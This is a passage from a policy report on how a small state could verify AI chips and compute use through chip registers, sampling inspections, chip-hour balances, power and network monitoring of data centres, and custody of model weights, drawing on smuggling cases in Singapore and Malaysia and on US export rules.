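If the register lists 20,000 accelerators and the stocktake finds 19,991, nine are missing. The register gives their serial numbers, so someone can look for each one. Perhaps six are in a cupboard of spare parts and two have mistyped serial numbers, which leaves one still to be explained.

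Repairs are probably the easiest way to cheat. A company that wants to sell 200 working accelerators abroad could report them as failed, and the false reports would be hard to notice among 600 real ones. The authority should therefore keep a returned accelerator in the register until the manufacturer confirms its arrival. It could also require an official to watch recyclers destroy accelerators, which might take a day for 150 modules.

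### Matching the books with exporters

IAEA staff match each country's uranium imports with the exporter's report. No international body does this for chips, so a small state would have to ask foreign companies or governments for their export figures.

American exporters already supply some of the data to their own government. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if someone files a monthly report on the shipments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so even if Washington shared the reports, a small state could check how many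 accelerators had arrived but not whether they were the same ones that had been shipped.

A national register has to use delivery addresses rather than sales figures. Nvidia billed 22% of one quarter's sales to Singapore, but chips physically delivered there made up less than 1% of its revenue, as a minister told Singapore's parliament in February 2025. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* reports both figures. Companies with offices in Singapore had ordered the chips and sent them elsewhere, so a register built on invoices would have listed a large stock that never entered the country.

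### Where chips are harder to track than uranium

Used accelerators are easy to sell, unlike the uranium shielding in a hospital, which has little resale value. Resale is usually legal, so the authority can't treat every change of owner as suspicious. It also can't give buyers two months to report, as the nuclear rules effectively do, because an accelerator can be in another country the next day.

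A crate of accelerators emits nothing that would reveal it, unlike forgotten uranium, which an official can find with a gamma-ray detector. Running chips do use electricity, and Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has proposed collecting power data along with chip numbers. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains that power use can't provide a count. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power, and the rest of the building uses electricity too. In the imagined state, removing 200 accelerators from the foreign-owned data centre would lower its consumption by about 1%, but so could a week of lighter use. Power data would be more useful for identifying a company that imported 5,000 accelerators and then used hardly any electricity.

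Chips also become obsolete. A significant quantity of plutonium will remain eight kilograms unless the IAEA changes the definition, but an accelerator may be worth replacing after a few years. The foreign company might then send 17,000 old accelerators abroad within a few months, just as their replacements arrive. The accounts would be busiest during those months, and a few hundred accelerators could most easily go missing unnoticed. The register also has to record performance as well as numbers, because 20,000 new accelerators could do several times the work of 20,000 old ones.

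Dummy items are a familiar problem in nuclear safeguards. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, in a case involving a company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that about $510 million of the equipment allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The court has not ruled on these claims, but replicas would easily fool an inspector who only reads labels.

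### How many missing accelerators would matter

The IAEA defines significant quantities for nuclear material, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI chips. One way to set one is to estimate how many accelerators a large AI training run requires.

Computation in such a run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The H100's speed can be estimated from the new BIS rule, which rates chips by total processing performance, meaning peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. One of the rule's thresholds is 12 million on this scale, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 therefore rates about 16,000, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits each.

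In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If an accelerator achieves 40% of its peak, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. There are 7.776 million seconds in 90 days, so one accelerator yields

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This example uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 3,215 accelerators, which is 16% of the imagined state's stock and more than its two local data centres hold combined.

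The figure depends on these assumptions. A 180-day training run would need half as many accelerators, and chips three times as fast would cut the number to a third. Even 200 H100s could train the model in about four years, though it would probably be outdated by then.

### How many to check

The authority does not have to find every accelerator every time. It can draw serial numbers at random from the register, go to the listed servers and confirm that the right modules are there. Suppose it checks n of the N accelerators on the register, and d of them are missing. The chance that any one missing accelerator is outside the sample is 1 − n/N. Treating these chances as independent, the authority overlooks all d with probability (1 − n/N)^d. If b is the chance of a miss that it will accept, then

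n = N(1 − b^(1/d)).

(The chances are not quite independent, but the error is small and leads to slightly more checks than necessary.)

With 20,000 accelerators and a 5% accepted chance of a miss, the numbers are as follows.

| Missing accelerators | FLOP they could do in 90 days | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3,215 | 10²⁵ | about 19 |
| 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | about 80 |
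| 200 | 6.2 × 10²³ | about 297 |
| 1 | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 19,000 |

An official might make 19 checks in a morning, while 297 is a serious but manageable job. Checking whole servers instead would reduce the number only slightly. If each server holds eight accelerators, the state has 2,500 servers, and detecting that 25 are missing still takes about 282 checks.

The formula works only if the operator can neither predict which accelerators the official will choose nor borrow replacements before she arrives. A visit announced a month ahead would give the operator time for both. Even a perfect random sample from the register can't reveal accelerators that nobody entered in it. To look for those, the official should pick some modules on the data-centre floor and check whether the register lists them, and compare imports with supply records.

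The larger target of 3,215 requires only 19 checks, but a smuggling network could exceed it by taking fewer accelerators from each of several countries. Suppose it takes 200 from each of 17 states like the imagined one, or 3,400 in all. If every state checks only 19, each has about a 17% chance of noticing anything. Across all 17 states, the checks would turn up about three missing accelerators. The governments that found them could easily put them down to clerical error, and most of the others would report that their accounts were in order, so only someone who compared the states' results could see a pattern.

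States with smaller stocks would be worse off. A country with 3,000 accelerators could lose all of them and still be under the limit, so the larger target would give it no reason to check any. Planning for 200 avoids this at a reasonable cost, and each of the 17 states by itself would then have a 95% chance of finding a gap. The choice of 200 is still a judgement, because a network that took 50 from each of 65 states would escape detection in nearly half of them, though it would need far more accomplices.

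### Malaysia controls what leaves

Malaysia controls exports of AI chips without having an opening inventory. Since July 2025 its government has required permits for high-performance AI chips of US origin to leave or pass through the country. But it requires no licence to import them, and data centres need not disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Officials therefore have some record of the chips that leave, but no reliable figures for the opening stock or for imports, which a material balance also requires.

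The gap embarrassed Malaysia in November 2026, when it had to respond to allegations that companies had sent restricted chips on to China. Johari said he had seen no documents showing this and that investigators would have to check customs declarations and shipping manifests. In December he asked Washington for a list of buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

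A planned law would require data centres to disclose the number of accelerators they import, their electricity use and their location. The government expects to bring it to parliament in 2027. Johari had not said whether companies would have to report serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, a company could import 1,000 new accelerators, send them abroad and replace them with 1,000 old ones, and its total would still be correct.

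The law would also cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This makes the register smaller and the law perhaps easier to pass, but the register's contents would change whenever the US revised its list of controlled chips.

### Singapore's fraud cases

HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that in November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's government tracked the chips deployed in the country and knew exactly how data centres used them, which is information Malaysia lacks. Outsiders can't verify his claim, and he had good reason to reassure Washington, but it is plausible because so few of the chips sold to Singapore are in the country.

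The country's criminal cases concern chips that passed through it. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies over servers bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Some of the accused allegedly told the suppliers that one of their own companies would be the end user, when the servers were going elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, so a routine comparison of records did not expose the deals.

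In November prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies. The two companies had acquired 917 servers worth over $100 million in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The authorities say the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, but not that all of them did. If each server had held four, the total would have been 3,668 accelerators, more than the 3,215 needed for a large training run. Each transaction would have averaged fewer than 100 accelerators, which would not have seemed unusual to a server maker.

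If these allegations are true, the suppliers accurately recorded what they shipped but not where it would end up. A register in Singapore could have exposed this fairly quickly, because the named end user would have had to list the servers at one of its own sites, where an official could have checked for them. A register in Malaysia, where the servers went next, could have shown whether they stayed there. But the two governments would have had to compare entries, and cooperation has been patchy even between police forces. Singapore's authorities said they received limited information or help from the United States during their 2025 investigation.

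### Licences and location checks

The American licensing rule gives the imagined state a practical reason to keep a register. BIS decides license applications case by case, considering how effective a country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A state that can say where its last 20,000 accelerators are should have a better chance of getting a license for the next shipment, though BIS has not promised this.

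The US Congress may also require chips to have location or inventory monitoring. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking mechanism for advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

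The version that a House committee approved in March also allowed a non-electronic mechanism, periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because a company could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument is sound, and predictable visits would also undermine the sampling calculation.

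In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's electronic tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

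On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. It had already required the software of new official partners in Southeast Asia. The software covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not said what happens to customers who fail them.

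The software runs on each server, reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia operates. It can estimate a chip's location from the time messages take to travel between the chip and a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 4 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 400 km from the server. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can also cause delay. For a small state, the method might show that an accelerator is in the region and not in China, but it could not easily show which side of a nearby border the accelerator was on.

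The authority would also need to verify each chip's identity. Newer Nvidia chips support cryptographic attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to prove that it is genuine. Fleet Intelligence offers this for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, which includes the H100, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). If the imagined state's accelerators are H100s, it would have weaker protection against an operator who tampers with the software so that it keeps reporting chips that have already left. Accelerators stored in crates do not report at all. The authority could use the software to decide where to inspect first, but it would still have to send inspectors.

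Vendor counts can also leave a dispute unresolved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Later that month the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist over alleged diversion to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An independent register would have given both sides a dated list of serial numbers to consult, though it might not have settled the dispute.

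### Cost, privacy and sovereignty

Operators may object that a register costs money and slows investment. A company that owns 17,000 expensive accelerators should already have much of the information, since it needs an inventory for repairs and insurance. The burden is heavier for the university, which has far fewer accelerators to spread the cost of software and staff across, so it could reasonably report through a simple spreadsheet.

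Losing access to chips could cost far more. The bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the new US restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This assumed six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of construction. A register can't guarantee that the US will approve licences, so only part of the benefit of avoiding this loss can be credited to it.

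A small state's register would do very little to limit China's total computing power while the US licenses large chip sales to Chinese companies. The US government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to these companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Catching 3,215 accelerators would amount to less than 0.4% of that number. The register would be more useful against a group that could not get a licence for any chips, or under an international agreement that limited large training runs. It would also become more useful if Congress stopped most of the licensed sales, as another measure in the defence bill would do for newer chips.

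Companies also worry about confidentiality. A list of accelerators reveals how much capacity a firm has and would help a thief choose a target. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, points out that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that firms renting out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. He recommends a secure and confidential reporting system. The register can avoid part of the problem by recording who owns each accelerator and where it is, without naming the customers who rent time on it. A separate record should cover what the accelerators are used for. The government could publish national totals, but with 85% of the stock in one data centre, even the total would reveal roughly how many accelerators that centre's owner has.

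Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. States accept nuclear safeguards by treaty, and the IAEA answers to a board of many governments. But one exporting country and one company do much of the checking of chips today, for purposes that importing countries may not share. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that an opposition member asked in Malaysia's parliament whether the country would have to follow American sanctions against China, its largest trading partner. The deputy trade minister replied that Malaysia would conduct its own review under its own law. Singapore likewise says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it acts against companies that use its territory to evade them and lets American officials carry out checks.

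A national register could strengthen a small state's position by giving it its own record of the chips in its data centres. Without that record, it has to accept the US government's or Nvidia's account, or reject it without evidence. The register would let the state correct a false accusation and decide which facts to share. It would still depend on American suppliers, who could stop selling to it if it shared too little, but it could define for itself which chips to register. If the definition used performance instead of American export rules, the register would also cover Chinese accelerators, and a change in US policy would not alter which chips it covered.

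## National records of compute use

With a complete chip register, the imagined state's authority would know that one data centre has 17,000 accelerators, but not what they were used for last month. The same accelerators can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that registries and location checks are therefore not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

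Anyone who doubts a uranium stocktake can weigh the material again, but computation can't be measured after it has happened. It may leave logs, an electricity bill and a product such as a trained model, but the model's file doesn't show how many hours of computation went into it. An authority therefore depends on records made at the time.

### A balance in chip-hours

The authority can still compare the amount of computation the accelerators could have performed with the amount their operators report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. Operators add up their declared and verified uses to show that too little capacity is left over for a forbidden training run. The example below uses invented figures, laid out like a nuclear material balance.

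The unit is the chip-hour, meaning one accelerator available or in use for one hour. Over 90 days, 20,000 accelerators provide 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours.

| Use over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training | 26.0 |
| Running models | 12.0 |
| Idle or in repair | 3.0 |
| Unexplained | 2.2 |
| Total capacity | 43.2 |

The unexplained hours equal about 1,020 accelerators running continuously for the quarter. At the rate used earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second), a chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the unexplained hours could have supplied about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is too little for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would need about 6.9 million chip-hours.

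The same gap in four consecutive quarters would total 8.8 million chip-hours, which is enough. The authority therefore has to add up the gaps from successive periods, as the IAEA does with uranium. It also needs a separate balance for each site, because the same gap would be 6% of the hours at the foreign-owned data centre, which might be poor bookkeeping, but a third of the hours at the two smaller sites.

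Some gap is normal because jobs crash and lose their logs, and an operator may not record how long a server sat idle between jobs. The IAEA publishes an expected measurement uncertainty for each type of nuclear plant, but data centres have no agreed figure. The authority would have to learn from several years of records whether a 5% gap is unusual.

### Number format, utilisation and false labels

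The conversion from hours to FLOP depends heavily on the length of the numbers the accelerators process, because they work faster with shorter ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the imagined state's accelerators also double their speed at 8 bits, the 2.2 million unexplained hours could yield any of the following.

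| Number format | 20% of peak speed | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

The highest figure is pessimistic because developers usually keep some training steps in longer formats. But it is almost 10²⁵, so an authority that doesn't know the format or utilisation can't safely rule out a large run.

Repeated calculations also make compute records harder to check. Chips often redo calculations during training to save memory, so a run that its developer describes as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. At the stated rate, the difference is about 3.5 million chip-hours, which an operator could use for something else while falsely claiming that they went to repeated calculations.

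False labels are a greater risk than the unexplained hours. An operator with 2.2 million unexplained hours would need another 4.7 million to hide the large run. It could get them by mislabelling 40% of the hours it reports as spent running models, but not by reporting busy accelerators as idle, because the whole idle category is only 3 million hours.

Operators could hide an even larger training run in the training category, whose 26 million hours could produce 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they reported those hours as eight models of equal size, each would use 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the threshold, even if all eight were stages in training one model. The authority should therefore direct most of its checking to the 41 million hours that operators have explained.

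### Compute thresholds in law

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk comes from Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act. The Act allows general-purpose models above the threshold, but a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer has extra duties, such as testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

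The threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, which may span several sites and several quarters. A country can therefore use its chip-hour balance to check part of a developer's figure, but not to replace it. The duties fall on the company that puts the model on the EU market, so a small state outside the EU would need its own law to require anything from the data centre.

The United States had a reporting threshold ten times as high. Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order was in force only from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025. A run of that size would occupy all 20,000 of the imagined state's accelerators for about 145 days.

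Both thresholds are only a rough guide to danger. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computation. A chip-hour balance would miss those uses even if every entry were correct.

### Evidence an authority could use

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity for inspectors to analyse later. Researchers have since added methods that rely less on the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues outlined plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but they expect operators to be able to evade the technical methods until much more research is done. Their analysis concerns thousands of chips working for months, which is the scale of the imagined state.

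| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity records | Cloud provider | Who rented the hours | Established practice in export control |
| Job logs and bills | Data centre; customer has invoices | Hours per customer and job | Audits proposed, not yet in use for export control |
| Power readings | Authority, if it owns the meter | Energy used, and the rhythm of training | Single chips and simulated data centres |
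| Network measurements | Operator keeps the data, authority the fingerprints | What entered and left the site | Design only |
| Signed hardware reports | Operator, from its chips | Operations that went into a model | Design only |
| Re-run samples | Operator keeps the inputs and settings | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Running models, on four Nvidia chip types |

### Customer records and job logs

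A cloud provider could ask each large customer for its legal name, owners, directors and intended use, and compare the answers with company registers. A small biology laboratory that rented thousands of accelerators would stand out, but a front company with a plausible line of business would not. Avellar and Grunewald, whose ratings are based on judgement rather than tests, rate this comparison as having low effectiveness on its own.

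The same provider could calculate each customer's computation by multiplying peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and the number of accelerators, then compare the total with the hours billed. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors review such figures twice a year, and rate this method "medium". The customer's invoice is a second record of those hours, much as a uranium buyer's books are a check on the seller's. But a company that trains models on its own accelerators sends no invoice. If the owner of the 17,000 accelerators also uses them, 85% of the state's capacity has only one set of records.

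Readings from the chips can help check the labels in the job log. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but was only 43–87% accurate on the hardest disguised tasks. It wrongly classified about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, it would flag some 370,000 of the 12 million hours the imagined state spent honestly running models, and someone would have to investigate them.

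These readings are most useful to a data centre checking on a tenant, who can disguise the work but normally can't alter what the host measures. But the owner of the hardware could invent readings, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) note in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

### Power readings

An authority that owns the power meter does not have to trust the operator's software, but total energy is a poor measure of computation. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, so it can do its declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham give the limit that energy sets on hidden work as

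hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + slack in overheads] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Suppose an operator declares 5 × 10²⁵ operations that could plausibly take between 0.8 and 1.0 picojoules each, while hidden operations take 0.5 picojoules each. Ignoring overheads such as cooling, the operator could hide at most (5 × 10²⁵ × 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold. The hidden work would also have to fit into the time left over from the declared work.

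Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, a meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machines' full capacity at peak speed. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. With the tightest restrictions, which include re-running the declared work under known operating conditions, it falls to 0.059. The imagined state's peak capacity over 90 days is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 0.059 of that is 9.2 × 10²⁴. If the A100 results hold for the state's chips, then even in the best case a meter couldn't rule out a hidden run close to the EU threshold.

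Changes in power use over time are more revealing. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the cycle in simulated data-centre readings. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, provided the meter took at least two readings a second.

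The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 1% per five-minute window, which would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so they also developed a test that accumulates evidence over many windows. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. Its strongest form hid up to 73% of windows, but the longer test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. The disguise also slowed learning in an experiment with a small model, where the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, 2.2 million hidden hours would achieve only as much as about 1.1 million ordinary ones.

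This is promising, but there are no results yet from a real data centre, where batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the cycle. Some ordinary work is also periodic and would set off the alarm. Training is legal in the imagined state, and the cycle does not show how large a run is or whether it is the one its operator declared. A meter would be most useful at a site that claims to run models but not train them. If the telephone company's data centre made that claim, any sign of sustained training there would need an explanation.

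A probe on an individual chip's power cable gives more detail. Using readings from one Nvidia H200, Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished between training, running models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. Their improved detector caught the disguise that was hardest to detect only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. It is uncertain how well these results carry over to other chips. Fitting 20,000 probes would be impractical, though inspectors could move a few between randomly chosen servers.

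### Network measurements and signed reports

An operator gains little from hidden computing work if it can't get the results out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data cable between the accelerators and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, it would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The authority would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later, the authority could choose hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility.

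The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, because 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96. But the operator would have to store a lot of data, and the authority would need to guard the building. A new cable that bypasses the device, or an employee who carries out a disk, would defeat the design. It also does not measure traffic between accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

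Other devices could record work closer to the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that attaches a verifiable receipt to each intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up, counting shared work only once. This would be much better evidence than an operator's estimate of utilisation. It would also reveal whether eight models reported separately were in fact stages of a single model.

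The system still has to be built. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that one part, software that translates the chips' instructions into a description an auditor can check, would take about four person-years. Baker and colleagues warn that states may not trust the chips' suppliers and may have to replace insecure chips. A small state that buys all its accelerators abroad could do little about either problem except wait for a design that larger buyers accept.

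### Re-running a sample

Re-running declared work is the closest equivalent to weighing uranium again. The operator keeps the inputs, outputs and settings of each job. The authority chooses some jobs, has a trusted machine repeat them and compares the results with the recorded outputs. For a long training run, the machine could repeat a short stretch between two saved versions of the model.

Tiny rounding differences between chips can make an honest operator's result look wrong, or give a dishonest operator an excuse for a mismatch. *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether the differences are small enough to be ordinary numerical noise. The operator has to declare the model, the number format and the random seed, among other settings. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of language-model outputs from four types of Nvidia chip,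 including the H100. With the right settings on record, the operator could no longer blame a mismatch on noise.

A small sample would be enough to catch large-scale false labelling. If 40% of the hours reported as running models were really spent on training, six checks of randomly chosen chip-hours would have about a 95% chance of including a false one. This assumes that a check always reveals a false label. Rerunning a job and comparing the outputs would not always do so, because an operator could finish the job in half an hour, report a full hour, and use the remaining time for training. The authority would therefore also have to measure how long the job should take.

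As with the chip register, a sample can't reveal what the operator left out of its records, so the authority still needs the hour balance. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs is an unsolved problem.

### The tenant abroad

Suppose a company in another country rents 3,215 of the accelerators for 90 days and trains a model over the internet. No accelerator crosses a border, so the register still correctly shows 20,000. The authority can't inspect the company's office, and the data centre's operator may know only the reseller that pays the bill.

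However, the authority could require the data centre's operator, as a condition of its licence, to identify every customer that uses more than 500,000 chip-hours in a quarter, including customers of resellers. That is equivalent to about 230 accelerators running continuously for the quarter, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. To use 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter without being reported, a tenant would have to pose as at least 14 separate customers, and ownership checks might connect some of them. The tenant could also divide the work between several countries. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information to catch this, as banks do to detect fraud.

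US law does not yet fill the gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report some of those customers' AI training. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would have to report the training of large models with potential for malicious cyber activity if they knew of it or deliberately ignored the signs. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still lists the rule as proposed. One of the two executive orders behind the rule, Order 14110, is no longer in force.

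A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control remote use of restricted chips as well as their export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

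BIS already has some indirect power because it can attach conditions on cloud use to chip export licences, and its November 2026 rule requires these licences for many more shipments. Americans may also need a licence to help train models if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries. An American licence could therefore require data centres in the imagined state to keep records that the state's own law does not mention.

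### Trade secrets

The most useful records are often those that companies most want to protect. A rival can learn from a detailed job log how a developer trains its models, and re-running a job may require access to the model. Records of model use can also contain users' private questions. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

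The authority doesn't need to hold all of this. Operators could keep the detailed logs and send the authority daily hashes of them, along with quarterly totals for each site and type of use and the names of the largest customers. An operator could still write a false log, but could not change it without being detected after learning which day the authority had chosen to check. For re-runs, the authority and the operator could use a secure facility that reveals only whether the results match. A small state may not be able to afford one, and a company may not want to send its model to one in another country.

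Some companies will still refuse to open certain records. The simplest response is to allow this and count the chip-hours in those records as unexplained. In the imagined state, a company that kept 5 million chip-hours secret would raise the unexplained total to 7.2 million, enough for a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The authority could then no longer rule out such a run.

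## Custody of stored model weights

Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has this file, some accelerators and knowledge of the model's structure can run the model without its developer's permission. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a thief could remove them and pass on the altered version. A state that tracks chips and computing time therefore has good reason to ask which models its data centres store and who could copy them.

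### A balance that always closes

Suppose the foreign-owned data centre in the imagined state stores three copies of a restricted model, and someone sends a fourth copy abroad. At the next stocktake the inspector finds all three files, so the amount unaccounted for is

(3 + 0 − 0) − 3 = 0.

Stealing uranium reduces the amount left, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original intact, so even a complete inventory can't show that nobody has stolen the model. An inventory can still reveal that a file has disappeared or that an unlisted one is on the site.

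Copying is also fast. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. By the time a report arrived on the nuclear timetable, a stolen model could have been in use for weeks.

The thief avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. In a study of how to secure model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 could hold the 1-terabyte model with some room to spare. A chip register designed to detect the loss of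 200 accelerators would probably not detect the loss of 16.

### Which models to register

Custody makes sense only for weights that their owner keeps restricted. RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once a developer has published a model. In June 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Guarding a copy at the imagined state's university would achieve nothing, and the university should not have to report it.

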